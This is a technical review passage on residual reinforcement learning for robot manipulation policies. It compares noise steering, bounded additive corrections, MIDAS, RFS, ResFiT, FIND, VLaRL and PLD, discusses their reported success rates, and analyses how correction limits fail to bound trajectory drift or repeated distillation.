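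$$x_0 = w, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\; v(x_k, t_k, s).$$

The trained network $v$ gives the direction of each step, and the final $x$ is the action. This action depends only on the state $s$ and the noise $w$, so we can write the base action as $b = F(s, w)$. The base policy normally draws $w$ from a normal distribution. In DSRL, which Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues introduced in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small policy learns to choose $w$ through reinforcement learning. The network $v$ stays frozen, and the robot executes $b$ unchanged.

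Suppose a few of the demonstrations passed the post on the right. The trained base policy might then turn any noise below 1.645 into −0.5 and any noise above it into 0.6. Standard normal noise exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time, so the base policy passes on the right in one attempt out of twenty. A steering policy that learns to supply the noise $w = 2$ passes on the right every time. This changes the action by 1.1, eleven times a limit of 0.1, but the base policy already produced 0.6 occasionally.

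By contrast, an additive correction of up to 0.1 can turn −0.5 into −0.45 and 0.6 into 0.65, but the gripper still passes on the right only 5% of the time. The correction refines whichever behaviour the base policy produces. Yuan and colleagues found that their corrected policies kept the base policy's different ways of doing a task.

Steering fails when the base policy has no suitable behaviour to select. If every demonstration passed on the left, all ordinary noise might lead to actions between −0.52 and −0.48. Some noise would in theory lead to the right side, because a smooth flow can be run backwards from any action, but that noise could be so unlike the noise used in training that the network's output would be unreliable. Steering methods therefore stay near ordinary noise.

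Lazzati and colleagues found little variety in the actions their trained diffusion policies produced, which suggests that steering may often have few alternatives to choose from.

### Predicting the complete action

Kowshik and colleagues reject the fixed limit for a similar reason. They train the base policy on a single demonstration, so there is no guarantee that a good action lies near the one it proposes. The network in MIDAS receives the base action as an input but outputs the executed action directly:

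$$a = \tanh\big(\mu_\theta(s,b) + \sigma_\theta(s,b)\,\xi\big), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Since $b$ is only an input, the result can lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

The size of the change needed can also vary from state to state. A robot might follow the base policy closely as it reaches across a table and then depart from it sharply when it grasps a handle. A fixed limit has to be large enough for the state that needs the largest change, and the residual policy may then make changes that large in any state. This is a drawback because Yuan and colleagues found that only a few critical states need adjustment. Tests that switch the correction on and off by state, like that of Dodeja and colleagues, do not remove this drawback, since the limit is the same wherever the correction is on.

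MIDAS still starts close to the base policy, because the network first learns to reproduce the base actions. Each later update shifts the network's targets only slightly. For example, if the critic's estimate rises by 2 per unit of action, 30 improvement steps of size 0.001 move an action by 0.06. But each update starts from the network's current actions, so over thousands of updates the distance from the base policy has no fixed limit.

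The tests covered two sets of simulated tasks. LIBERO-Long has ten tasks for a single arm, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. The RoboCasa tasks take place in kitchens. The base policy failed every time before it was given a demonstration. The table gives average success rates over three training runs, with 50 attempts per task.

| | Base after one demonstration | Noise steering | Imitating its own successes | DICE-RL | MIDAS |
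|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, ten tasks | 33.5% | 33.5% | 39.0% | 89.3% | 91.2% |
| RoboCasa, three tasks | 22.2% | 19.1% | 34.0% | 69.3% | 89.3% |

The RoboCasa averages leave out the dishwasher task. With its zeros included, MIDAS would average 67% and the base policy 17%.

The DICE-RL results weaken the case against a fixed limit. DICE-RL adds a correction to the base action, and in these experiments Kowshik and colleagues limited it to 0.5 in every dimension. It also penalises corrections unless the critic assigns the corrected action at least as high a value as the base action. Even so, it came within two points of MIDAS on LIBERO-Long, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. It learned faster than MIDAS on five of the ten tasks and more slowly on one. Its lower RoboCasa average comes largely from the coffee machine task, where the cause is more likely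 its handling of early successes than its limit.

So a generous fixed limit was good enough for most of these tasks. Kowshik and colleagues did not test a limit of 0.1, which might have been too small. The cleanest experiment would be to train MIDAS itself with several limits and leave everything else unchanged.

### Distances at a single state

Kowshik and colleagues examined one critical state in a LIBERO-Long episode to find out why noise steering did not help. They took 33 action samples from each method and measured how close these were to the base policy's samples.

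| Method | Smallest distance to the base policy's samples |
|---|---|
| Base policy, among its own samples | 0.014 |
| Noise steering | 0.024 |
| Imitating its own successes | 0.112 |
| MIDAS | 4.537 |

From this state, noise steering and imitation stayed near the base policy's actions and failed. MIDAS chose an action far from all of them and succeeded. The base policy's samples lay close together, so noise steering could select from almost no variety of actions. This fits noise steering's lack of improvement on LIBERO-Long as a whole.

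Each sample is a chunk of ten actions with seven numbers each, or 70 numbers in total. If a correction can change each number by at most $\alpha$, the greatest possible distance from the base action is

$$\alpha\sqrt{70} \approx 8.4\,\alpha.$$

A limit of 0.1 allows a distance of at most 0.84, and a limit of 0.5 allows at most 4.18. If Kowshik and colleagues measured the distances on the usual scale from −1 to 1, neither limit would have allowed the action that MIDAS chose.

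But the distance can be large even if the path is the same, because one of the seven numbers opens and closes the gripper. If MIDAS closed the gripper five actions earlier than the base policy and changed nothing else, five numbers would switch from −1 to 1 and the distance would be $2\sqrt{5}$, or about 4.47. Almost the whole distance could come from the timing of a grasp.

A single state is also weak evidence. Kowshik and colleagues picked it because it was critical, so it is probably not typical of the episode, let alone of ten tasks. MIDAS succeeded there with a distant action, but a closer one might have worked too. DICE-RL would have been the obvious comparison because it succeeded on most of these tasks with a limit of 0.5, but it is missing from the table. Distances averaged over whole episodes and many tasks would show how often success requires a large departure.

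### New behaviour and real hardware

In the post example, MIDAS has no size limit, so its network could output 0.6 in one step and reach the right side. Removing the limit doesn't make that action any easier to find, because training improves the network through small changes that follow the critic's slope, and every action between −0.5 and 0.4 gets no reward.

Kowshik and colleagues found it substantially harder to learn a distinct way of doing a task than to make the demonstrated way reliable. When they tested the trained policies with two objects swapped, average success on five tasks fell from 88.7% to zero. When the objects were instead moved by up to 5 cm, MIDAS succeeded in 63.6% of attempts on three tasks, compared with 10.4% for the base policy. At 20 cm, it succeeded in only 14.2%.

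More training helped when the objects were moved farther out of place in stages. After training with the moka pots up to 5, then 10, then 20 cm out of place, the success rate at 10 cm rose from 22.7% to 75.3%. On a task with soup and sauce cans, the same training raised it only from 14.0% to 28.7%.

Kowshik and colleagues also trained MIDAS on a physical two-armed robot, again from a single demonstration per task. The robot made 350 attempts at each task over 5 to 6 hours. They then tested each policy 15 times.

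| Task | Base policy | MIDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Put two blocks into separate containers | 40% | 67% |
| Put a knife and a donut on a plate | 27% | 80% |
| Average | 33.5% | 73.5% |

The increase from 4 to 12 successes on the second task is unlikely to be due to chance, but the increase from 6 to 10 on the first task could be.

The experiments on this robot used a fixed limit again. The improved actions that the network learned to imitate had to stay within 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, of the base policy's proposal at every joint except the grippers. This limit is loose, since rotating a shoulder joint 60 cm from the hand by 0.2 radians moves the hand by 12 cm. It also applies to the training targets, so it restrains the network's output without strictly bounding it. Even so, the hardware results are not evidence for doing without a limit.

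### Combining noise steering with a correction

Noise steering and additive corrections have opposite weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both. Su, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *RFS*, do this with a method called residual flow steering. A single small policy outputs both the noise $w$ and the correction $c$:

$$(w, c) \sim \pi_{\text{RFS}}(s), \qquad a = F(s, w) + c.$$

The same reward trains both outputs, and using them together can help. Suppose the base policy's occasional pass on the right were at 0.38 instead of 0.6, so that the gripper clipped the post. With steering alone, the gripper would hit the post every time. With a correction of 0.05 alone, it would clear the post, but only in the 5% of attempts that passed on the right. With both, at $w = 2$ and $c = 0.05$, the gripper would pass at 0.43 and succeed every time.

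In this combination, the size limit bounds only the distance between the executed action and $F(s, w)$, the action the base policy produces from the chosen noise. The executed action can still be far from what the base policy would usually have done. In the example, the robot passes the post on the other side even though the correction is only 0.05.

Su and colleagues tested the method in simulation on an arm with a multi-fingered hand. They recorded about 400 demonstrations per task with a virtual-reality headset, trained a flow policy on them, and then trained the steering and correction with PPO. Two of the comparison methods, Policy Decorator and ResiP, use only an additive correction.

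| Task | Base | Policy Decorator | ResiP | Noise steering | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 50% | 52% | 65% | 73% | 90% |
| Pick and place | 37% | 31% | 57% | 69% | 94% |
| Pack objects | 30% | 54% | 30% | 64% | 78% |
| Push an object, then grasp it | 13% | 18% | 17% | 43% | 72% |
| Stack objects | 6% | 0% | 67% | 14% | 95% |
| Pour | 15% | 17% | 24% | 27% | 87% |
| Average | 25% | 29% | 43% | 48% | 86% |

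The results mostly fit the explanation. ResiP's corrections did far better than steering on stacking, which requires precision. Steering did better when the robot had to push an object into position before grasping it, a task that requires the right overall strategy. On pouring, neither method helped much alone, but together they raised success to 87%.

Steering also did much better here than in the experiments with one demonstration, where it brought no improvement on average. A base policy trained on 400 demonstrations probably offers more behaviours to choose from. The robots and tasks also differ, so the number of demonstrations may not be the only reason.

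The comparison with ResiP is the fairest test of adding steering to a correction, because ResiP also learns with PPO. Policy Decorator uses SAC and depends on a well-chosen $\alpha$, and Su and colleagues do not say which value they used. Policy Decorator scored 0% on stacking, below the base policy's 6%, which suggests that its settings did not suit the task. Policy Decorator's results are therefore weak evidence about how well limited corrections can do after careful tuning.

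Fine-tuning the whole base policy did not close the gap. DPPO averaged 18%, and ReinFlow, a similar method for flow policies, averaged 41%. IQL, which learns from the demonstrations before training by trial and error, was the best of the other methods, averaging 49%.

### Small corrections on a real hand

For the physical robot, Su and colleagues distilled the simulated behaviour into a policy that takes three-dimensional camera data as input. They then improved this policy with 50 attempts that an operator had corrected. The operator could step in when the hand was within about 10 cm of the table, where most failures happened. Each correction could move the hand by at most 1.5 cm and the finger joints by at most 0.05 radians. This limit was also meant to help learning, because full manual control would have taken the data too far from the base policy's own behaviour.

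The robot learned from these recordings without further practice. Training rewarded actions that the critic rated highly and penalised corrections that differed from the operator's. The critic worked when it received the executed action, but versions that received the correction alone, or the base action and the correction separately, never succeeded.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Correction only | Noise steering only | Both combined |
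|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp, familiar objects | 43% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Grasp, unfamiliar objects | 30% | 45% | 48% | 74% |
| Pick and place, familiar objects | 50% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Pick and place, unfamiliar objects | 40% | 36% | 60% | 70% |

Combining steering with corrections helped most when the robot had to grasp unfamiliar objects. With familiar objects, the combination did no better than corrections alone, and imitation training on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations did slightly better, at 83%. On pick and place, most of the improvement came from steering. Adding corrections gained another ten points, but that could be chance, since there were only ten trials per unfamiliar object and 20 per familiar one.

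Corrections alone may have done so little for pick and place because of how the robot failed. Before fine-tuning, it often released an object at the wrong moment or in the wrong place. A 1.5 cm shift can improve a slightly off-centre grasp, but it cannot make up for releasing the object too soon.

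## Residual policies on vision-language-action models and physical robots

In most of the experiments so far, the residual policy corrected a fairly small network in simulation. On a physical robot, practice takes real time, someone has to put the objects back after each attempt, and a person or a program has to judge whether the attempt succeeded. VLAs are also slow. GR00T N1.5, an open VLA from NVIDIA that Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) used in *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement*, takes about 140 milliseconds to run and predicts 16 actions at a time. Their residual policy takes about 0.06 milliseconds, so it can correct each of those actions using a fresh observation.

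Training has to be short enough to run on a real robot or take place in a simulator. In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) developed ResFiT, which learns efficiently enough to train on the robot itself, although it did badly in the Res-HIL experiments. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, also trained on the robot, with a vision-language model providing most of the supervision. Kim and colleagues trained the residual only in simulation, as did Saito, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *VLaRL*.

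| System | Base policy | Robot and tasks | Reward | Practice | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResFiT | ACT | Humanoid, putting a ball in a box | 1 for success | 134 attempts, 15 minutes | 14% → 64% |
| ResFiT | ACT | Humanoid, passing a package between hands | 1 for success | 343 attempts, 76 minutes | 23% → 64% |
| FIND | $\pi_{0.5}$ | Eight tasks in one workspace | 1 for success, judged by a model | 456 attempts, 6 hours | 55% → 71.9% |
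| Object-centric residual | GR00T N1.5 | One arm, five tasks | Dense | Simulation only | 42% → 76% |
| VLaRL | Flower or GR00T N1.7 | One arm, four tasks | Progress plus a bonus for success | 60,000 simulated steps | Higher for every task and VLA |

### Learning on the robot

ResFiT is a successor to ResiP, with the same lead author. Its robot is a wheeled humanoid with two arms and two five-fingered hands, and each action sets 29 joint positions. The base policy is ACT, which is not a VLA. Each chunk of actions from ACT contains 870 numbers, but ResFiT corrects one action at a time, so the residual policy outputs only 29.

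ResFiT replaces ResiP's PPO with an off-policy algorithm. On a simulated task in which two arms put the lid on a box, this needed about 200,000 steps, compared with 40 million for PPO. The critic uses layer normalisation, as DAWN's does, and its targets look three steps ahead:

$$y = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3\, \bar{Q}(s_{t+3}, b_{t+3} + c_{t+3}).$$

Each update can therefore carry a success back three steps instead of one. The target is biased, though, because the two actions in between came from an earlier version of the residual policy, which may have been worse than the current one. In simulation, looking more than one step ahead was important when rewards were sparse, but looking too far ahead hurt performance.

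Before training, ResFiT fills its replay buffer with base actions plus random noise. Ma and colleagues found that this kind of noise ruined learning on their peg task. ResFiT may tolerate it better because half of every training batch comes from successful demonstrations, so the critic always has some reward to learn from.

In the humanoid tests, Ankile and colleagues ran the base policy and the corrected one from the same starting position for each arrangement of the objects, and learned which was which only afterwards. They chose the ball because the base policy handled it worst, so its 14% success rate with the ball is not typical. The base policy mostly failed by hovering over the ball and missing the grasp, which a small correction can fix.

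The 15 and 76 minutes count only the robot's own data. Updating the networks took longer than collecting the data, and an operator had to reset the scene and mark each attempt as a success or a failure. The base policies had also learned from about 1,000 and 900 demonstrations. ResFiT's failures in the Res-HIL experiments came after only 100 demonstrations and on tasks such as inserting a peg, which require much more precision than dropping a ball into a box. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but quick improvement on one robot does not guarantee quick improvement on another.

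Ankile and colleagues also observed that policies trained without the frozen base became faster but too aggressive for real hardware. They therefore describe the base policy as an implicit safety constraint. For safety, the robot also had force limits at its wrists and a program that prevented its limbs from colliding with each other. They see a drawback in that the corrected robot stays close to the base policy's way of doing a task and cannot discover a fundamentally different one.

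FIND reduces the operator's work. After each attempt, most systems need someone to restore the scene, but FIND leaves the objects where they are and asks a vision-language model which of its eight tasks the robot could practise next. If one task is to put a cube into a bowl, for example, a success makes it possible to practise taking the cube out. Among the feasible tasks, FIND favours those with low recent success rates. If $\hat p_i$ is the success rate over the last 20 attempts at task $i$, the chance of choosing that task is proportional to

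$$w_i = \max(\epsilon,\, 1 - \hat p_i),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small minimum. A task at 30% gets a weight of 0.7 and a task at 90% gets 0.1, so the robot practises the weaker one seven times as often when both are possible. The vision-language model then compares pictures from before and after the attempt and decides whether it succeeded.

In a typical six-hour run, people stepped in 30 times to repair the scene, or about once every 15 attempts, and never had to label a success. The 17-point improvement is modest, but the robot made only about 57 attempts per task on average, while MIDAS used 350 on each of its real tasks. Fang and colleagues had people judge the final success rates independently, so errors by the vision-language model cannot have inflated them. Such errors could still have slowed learning by giving the critic false targets.

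FIND also checks the critics' estimates before executing a correction, and it can skip the correction. *ReCoVLA* (2026) and *CereVLA* (2026) likewise apply corrections selectively.

### Corrections for robot hands

Hands with many joints make exploration difficult because most random combinations of finger movements are useless. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a residual policy to correct a VLA that controls two arms and two hands with a total of 54 joints. They first trained a network to compress each hand's 20 joint commands into nine numbers that capture coordinated movements. The residual policy adds its correction to these numbers, and a decoder turns the sum into joint commands.

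A size limit of 0.1 on a joint angle caps the movement of that joint, but the same limit on a compressed number caps a change that may move several fingers at once, by amounts that depend on the decoder and the hand's current position. An engineer who wants a limit in degrees has to work it out from the decoder or limit the joint commands separately.

In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a robot succeeded in 20 of 20 trials on each of five tasks with marker pens, such as turning a pen in the hand and writing with it. The residual policy accounts for only part of this result, because the researchers began with 200 demonstrations per task, then added human corrections, and used reinforcement learning only where systematic failures remained. Twenty successes in a row are also compatible with a true success rate of about 86%. Wuji Technology, the company behind the work, makes robot hands and so has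 an interest in good results.

### Training in simulation with object positions

A residual policy trained only in simulation cannot damage a real robot during training, but its corrections must also work on real hardware. ResiP's corrections could not transfer directly because they depended on exact positions. A residual policy that uses camera images does not need exact positions, but it must handle the differences between simulated and real images.

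Kim and colleagues give the residual policy the estimated position and orientation of each relevant object, the state of the robot and the base action. A tracking program computes the objects' positions from real camera images. To imitate the tracker's errors, the simulator shifts each position by up to 5 mm and each orientation by up to about 6 degrees. It also withholds the object's position on 10% of the training steps, so the residual policy learns what to do when the tracker loses an object.

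The VLA still needs images, so the team trained two copies of it, one on real images and the other on simulated ones. They recorded 30 demonstrations per task on the real robot and replayed the same commands in the simulator. Because both copies were trained on the same actions, they made similar mistakes, such as stopping above a cube without grasping it. The residual policy learned to correct the simulated copy and then worked on the real one without further training.

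| Task | Simulation, base | Simulation, with residual | Real robot, base | Real robot, with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 4.3/20 | 20.0/20 | 7/20 | 17/20 |
| Put a cube in a bowl | 7.0/20 | 17.0/20 | 9/20 | 16/20 |
| Stack two cubes | 10.0/20 | 14.7/20 | 7/20 | 15/20 |
| Close a drawer | 11.3/20 | 19.7/20 | 14/20 | 20/20 |
| Stand a cup upright | 5.3/20 | 14.7/20 | 5/20 | 8/20 |

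The result on the cup was weaker than the average. Successes rose from 5 to 8 in 20 trials, which could easily be chance, although success nearly tripled in simulation. The base policy did about equally badly in both settings, so the problem seems to be that the correction transfers poorly to the real robot. Kim and colleagues warn that friction and the softness of the gripper differ between simulation and reality, and turning a cup upright probably depends on both.

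The residual policy's success depended heavily on its inputs. Across all five tasks, the base VLA alone succeeded in 42 of 100 trials on the real robot. With a residual policy that used object positions, the robot succeeded in 76. Two other designs brought almost no benefit: a residual policy that used images succeeded in 47 trials, and a policy distilled from one that knew the exact simulated state succeeded in 46. The policy that used object positions fell to 52 when it was trained without artificial errors and missing positions.

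The corrected robot also did things absent from the demonstrations. It nudged a badly turned cube into a better orientation before grasping it, and it kept pressing on the drawer when the base policy would have lifted off too early. These are new steps within a familiar task, which fits Ankile and colleagues' view that a residual policy does not find an entirely new strategy. Successful attempts were 9% to 22% shorter with the correction.

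With a stronger base VLA, $\pi_{0.5}$, the real robot put the cube in the bowl in 17 of 20 trials with the correction and 17 of 20 without it. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the residual policy's correction stays near zero when the base policy is already right. Equal totals are weak evidence for that, because the correction could have made some attempts succeed and others fail.

The correction also introduced a new kind of failure. The tracker sometimes drifted away from the cube or locked onto a reflection on the table while its reported confidence stayed high, and the residual policy then pushed the gripper in the wrong direction. The base VLA does not use the tracker, so it could not have failed this way by itself.

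### Using the VLA's internal representation

An object tracker has to know in advance which objects matter, and that can change with the instruction. If a red and a blue block lie on the table, "push the red block" and "push the blue block" call for different corrections in the same scene. VLaRL makes use of the fact that the VLA has already processed the images and the instruction. Inside the VLA, one part turns them into a large table of numbers, and another part, the action head, turns this table into actions. VLaRL averages the table into a single list $z$, called the latent, and gives it to the residual policy:

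$$a = b + \alpha\, v(z, b, q, f), \qquad \alpha = 0.10.$$

Here $v$ is the residual network's output, which lies between −1 and 1 in each dimension, $q$ is the robot's state, and $f$ is the force at its wrist.

A simulated picture and a real picture of the same scene produce different latents, so VLaRL needs a translator. Saito and colleagues rebuilt their real demonstrations in simulation and trained a small network $M$, the mapper, to move the simulated tables of numbers $Z$ towards the real ones. The two recordings of a demonstration do not match frame by frame, so the training method, optimal transport, looks for the cheapest overall matching between the two sets. The cost of matching simulated frame $i$ with real frame $j$ is

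$$C_{ij} = \frac{\lVert M(Z_i^{\text{sim}}) - Z_j^{\text{real}} \rVert^2}{N} + 0.5\,(\tau_i - \tau_j)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of entries in the table and $\tau$ is the fraction of the attempt that has passed. The second term makes it expensive to match the start of one attempt with the end of another. The mapper is necessary only during training in simulation, since the real robot produces real latents anyway.

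Training also pulls the residual policy towards the demonstrations. The target for its output is the difference between the demonstrated action and the base action, divided by $\alpha$. The output cannot exceed 1 in magnitude, so the policy can copy small differences fully but large ones only in part. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a difference of 0.05 gives a target of 0.5, which is within the limit, but a difference of 0.25 gives a target of 2.5, which the policy cannot reach.

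The tasks were pressing a button, pushing a block, stacking cups and closing a drawer, with 40 real trials per task for each VLA. Flower's success rate rose from 67.5% to 100% at pressing the button and from 22.5% to 50% at pushing the block. GR00T N1.7 improved from 17.5% to 45% at stacking cups. Flower's gain at stacking cups was small, but its base policy was already much better at this task in reality than in simulation.

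Removing the latent from Flower's residual policy lowered real-world success rates on all four tasks. The rate fell to 70% on the button task and 20% on the block task, almost exactly what the base policy achieved without any correction. Saito and colleagues also estimated how much each input influenced the size of the correction and attributed 72% to 91% of it to the latent. This estimate is less convincing than the removal test because the latent contains 1,024 or 2,048 numbers, while all the other inputs together contain 17.

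Training without the mapper was far more damaging. The real robot failed all 40 block-pushing trials and all 40 cup-stacking trials. The base VLA alone had succeeded in 9 of 40 block-pushing trials. It was frozen and received the same real images as before, so the badly trained correction eliminated those successes, even though it was limited to 0.10.

Saito and colleagues also tested whether the corrected robot could still follow instructions about objects absent from the residual policy's training. They replaced the rectangular blocks with a star and a triangle, and the cups used in training with a sky-blue cup and a green one. Each instruction specified which block to push or which cup to put inside the other, and they swapped the objects' sides and roles between trials. Success rose from 16 to 23 of 40 trials with the blocks and from 22 to 25 with the cups.

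Saito and colleagues conclude that the correction preserves the VLA's choice of object. The results support this only indirectly, because the success rate depends on both choosing the right object and handling it properly. A robot that chose the wrong object more often but pushed more firmly could have scored the same. Both increases are also small enough to be due to chance. Counting how often the robot reached for the wrong object with and without the correction would be more informative. Still, if the correction had often drawn the robot to the wrong object, success would probably have fallen.

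### Putting the corrections back into the VLA

Keeping a separate residual policy for each task is awkward when a VLA is meant to do hundreds of tasks. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) present PLD (probe, learn, distil), a method that uses residual policies to produce training data and then discards them.

The frozen VLA first attempts each task. The program keeps the successful attempts, 50 per task in the main comparison, and pretrains a critic on them with Cal-QL. A residual policy then learns from a sparse reward, with half of every batch drawn from these successes. The correction is limited to 0.5 on the simulated LIBERO tasks and 0.1 on SimplerEnv, another set of tasks. In the comparison, larger limits made early exploration unstable and smaller ones lowered the final success rate.

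Pretraining the critic worked in PLD, although Ma and colleagues found it useless or harmful with SAC, the algorithm PLD uses. One difference is that Cal-QL keeps the critic's estimates low for unfamiliar actions. Another is that the trouble in DAWN's experiments came from a nearly deterministic policy, and PLD's residual policy, which starts with random weights, may not be nearly deterministic. PLD's success rate still dipped at the start of training.

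When the residual policies succeed more than 95% of the time, PLD records new demonstrations. Each begins with the base VLA acting alone for a random number of steps $T_0$, and then the correction switches on:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} b_t & \text{if } t < T_0, \\ b_t + c_t & \text{if } t \ge T_0. \end{cases}$$

With this probing step, if the VLA tends to push a cube into a corner, some recordings will show how to get it out. Recordings of the corrected policy running from start to finish would rarely include this situation, because that policy avoids it. Allowing $T_0$ to reach 60% of an episode gave the best results.

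Finally, ordinary imitation training teaches the VLA to reproduce the successful recordings from all the tasks together. The finished VLA runs alone.

On three groups of LIBERO tasks, this raised the average success rate of the VLA $\pi_0$ from 93.4% to 97.2% and that of OpenVLA from 91.8% to 99.2%. On four SimplerEnv tasks, Octo, a smaller VLA, improved from 71.8% to 96.6%. The paper's headline claim is a gain of over 50% on SimplerEnv, but only one of the four tasks, picking up a carrot, improved that much.

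To find out whether the new data also helps on other tasks, Xiao and colleagues trained $\pi_0$ on some of 90 tasks and tested it on all of them. They compared PLD's recordings with human demonstrations and the VLA's own successes as training data.

| Training data | Seen tasks, 10% of the set | Unseen tasks, 10% of the set | Seen tasks, 60% of the set | Unseen tasks, 60% of the set | All 90 tasks in training |
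|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLD | 94.1% | 24.4% | 87.2% | 28.3% | 87.1% |
| Human demonstrations | 79.6% | 21.4% | 82.9% | 28.6% | 81.5% |
| The VLA's own successes | 52.3% | 5.6% | 50.6% | 6.2% | 48.8% |

PLD's data was better than human demonstrations on the tasks in training and about equal on the others, but human demonstrations were better on longer tasks that combine several skills. The VLA gained much less from copying its own successes (bottom row), which shows that the reward-trained corrections were important.

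On a real Franka arm, Xiao and colleagues first trained $\pi_0$ on 200 human demonstrations. The residual policies reached 100% success within two hours, and the robot recorded 200 successes for retraining. The retrained VLA picked up a cube in 30 of 30 trials. Retraining on data from RLPD, which learned without the base policy, gave 16 of 30, and further training on human data gave 10. The weaker versions often pushed the cube into one corner, where the gripper got stuck. All the versions inserted a peg in 30 of 30 trials.

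They also trained two arms to insert a graphics card into a computer, move it to another slot and take it out again. Each of the four stages took up to eight hours of training. The retrained policy then repeated the cycle for at least an hour without help. Some attempts failed, but the robot recovered from them.

ResiP succeeded considerably less often after distillation, but PLD's retrained VLA did better than the average residual policy that had produced its data. The tasks probably explain part of the difference, because assembling furniture depends more on quick corrections than most LIBERO tasks do. Kim and colleagues also retrained their VLA, using successful attempts that the real robot made with corrections applied. They report that this led to a higher success rate and shorter attempts than retraining on the base policy's own attempts, and that one VLA can learn corrections from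 several tasks.

### The base policy moves

Retraining changes what the size limit refers to. Call the original base policy $\pi_0$ and suppose that a first residual policy adds corrections of at most $\alpha$. If distillation copies the corrected policy perfectly, the copy is the new base policy, and the next residual policy may add up to $\alpha$ to that. After round $k$ the base policy is

$$\pi_{k+1}(s) = \pi_k(s) + c_k(s), \qquad |c_k(s)| \le \alpha \text{ in every dimension},$$

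and after $n$ rounds the distance from the original at a given state is at most

$$|\pi_n(s) - \pi_0(s)| \le |c_0(s)| + \dots + |c_{n-1}(s)| \le n\alpha.$$

If the original policy moves the gripper 2 mm forward in some state and each correction may add up to 2 mm, three rounds can increase the movement to 8 mm, even though each round stays within its limit. With actions that range from −1 to 1 and the limit of 0.5 that PLD uses on LIBERO, two rounds can move an action from the middle of the range to either end, and four can move it from one end to the other.

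The bound gives the largest possible change, and actual changes may be much smaller. A later correction can undo an earlier one, and the incentive to change weakens once the robot succeeds reliably, although discounting can still reward it for moving a little faster in every round. Xiao et al. and Kim et al. each describe a single round of retraining, so their results do not show how the changes add up over many rounds.

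Real copies are not exact either. If the imitation error in round $k$ is $e_k(s)$, the bound becomes

$$|\pi_n(s) - \pi_0(s)| \le n\alpha + |e_0(s)| + \dots + |e_{n-1}(s)|,$$

and $\alpha$ does not limit the errors. They are likely to be largest in states that the recordings do not cover, including states from entirely different tasks, because retraining changes weights that all the tasks share. Xiao and colleagues suspect that PLD's recordings make the VLA forget less because they stay close to its own behaviour. In their plots, attempts by the corrected policy alone took quite different paths from the base policy's, and attempts that began with probing stayed nearer to them.

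Ankile and colleagues see the accumulation as a reason to distil. They suggest that putting the improvements back into the base policy would give the residual policy "more room" to improve further. But an engineer who chose $\alpha$ to keep the robot near a tested policy would see this as a loss of control. Switching off the latest correction restores $\pi_n$, which may be less thoroughly tested than $\pi_0$.

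Keeping a copy of the original policy $\pi_0$ and clipping each executed action to within $\alpha$ of $\pi_0(s)$ would preserve the original reference, however many rounds had passed. This would require running two large models on the robot. With a flow policy, both models would need the same input noise, since otherwise random variation would count as a change. The clipping would also remove the extra room for change that made distillation attractive.

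## How far a limited correction can move the robot

Even when nobody retrains the base policy, the size limit controls less of the robot's behaviour than it may seem to. Let $s_t$ be the state that the corrected robot has reached at step $t$, and $b(s_t)$ the base policy's action there. The limit guarantees that

$$|a_{t,i} - b_i(s_t)| \le \alpha \quad \text{in every dimension } i.$$

This holds in every state the robot visits, even if training went badly and the corrections are useless. But it compares two commands in the same state, and the correction changes which states the robot visits. If $s_t^0$ is the state that the base policy would have reached by itself, the commands in the two runs differ by

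$$a_t - b(s_t^0) = c_t + \big[b(s_t) - b(s_t^0)\big].$$

The limit applies only to the correction $c_t$. The term in brackets is the base policy's reaction to being in a different place, and it can be much larger than $\alpha$.

Yuan and colleagues introduced the limit to keep the trajectory close to the original one, because straying too far usually leads to failure. But the limit applies to each action separately, so whether it keeps the trajectory close depends on how the base policy responds to a small displacement.

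### How the gap between two runs grows

Consider a gripper that moves along a line, where each action adds some distance to its position $x$. The base policy steers towards a moving reference point $x^*(t)$ and removes a fraction $k$ of the remaining distance at every step. The corrected robot does the same and adds a correction $r(t)$:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + k\,[x^*(t) - x(t)] + r(t).$$

The uncorrected robot obeys the same equation without $r(t)$. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the reference point and leaves the gap $d$ between the two robots:

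$$d(t+1) = (1-k)\,d(t) + r(t), \qquad |r(t)| \le \alpha.$$

Suppose both robots start in the same place and $\alpha$ corresponds to 5 mm. With $k = 0.2$, the base policy removes a fifth of the gap at every step. At 25 mm it would remove 5 mm, the most the correction can add, so the gap stays under 25 mm however long the task lasts. With $k = 0$, the base policy makes the same movements wherever the gripper is, so the gap can grow by 5 mm at every step and reach 500 mm in 100 steps.

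A cloned policy may even react in the wrong direction when it reaches unfamiliar states. With $k = -0.1$, it enlarges the gap by 10% at every step, and a steady push of 5 mm gives

$$d(t) = 5 \times \frac{1.1^t - 1}{0.1} \text{ mm},$$

which is 5.8 m after 50 steps. No tabletop arm reaches that far. Long before then the arm would have hit something or come to a joint limit, and the linear model would have ceased to hold. The calculation shows only that a 5 mm limit no longer says anything useful about where the gripper will be.

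The direction of the corrections also matters. The table compares a steady push at the limit with independent corrections drawn at random from −5 to 5 mm. For the random corrections, it shows the standard deviation of the gap.

| Base policy's reaction to a gap | Steady push, 50 steps | Steady push, 100 steps | Random corrections, 50 steps | Random corrections, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 20% per step | Just under 25 mm | Just under 25 mm | 5 mm | 5 mm |
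| None | 250 mm | 500 mm | 20 mm | 29 mm |
| Adds 10% per step | 5,800 mm | Outside the model | 740 mm | Outside the model |

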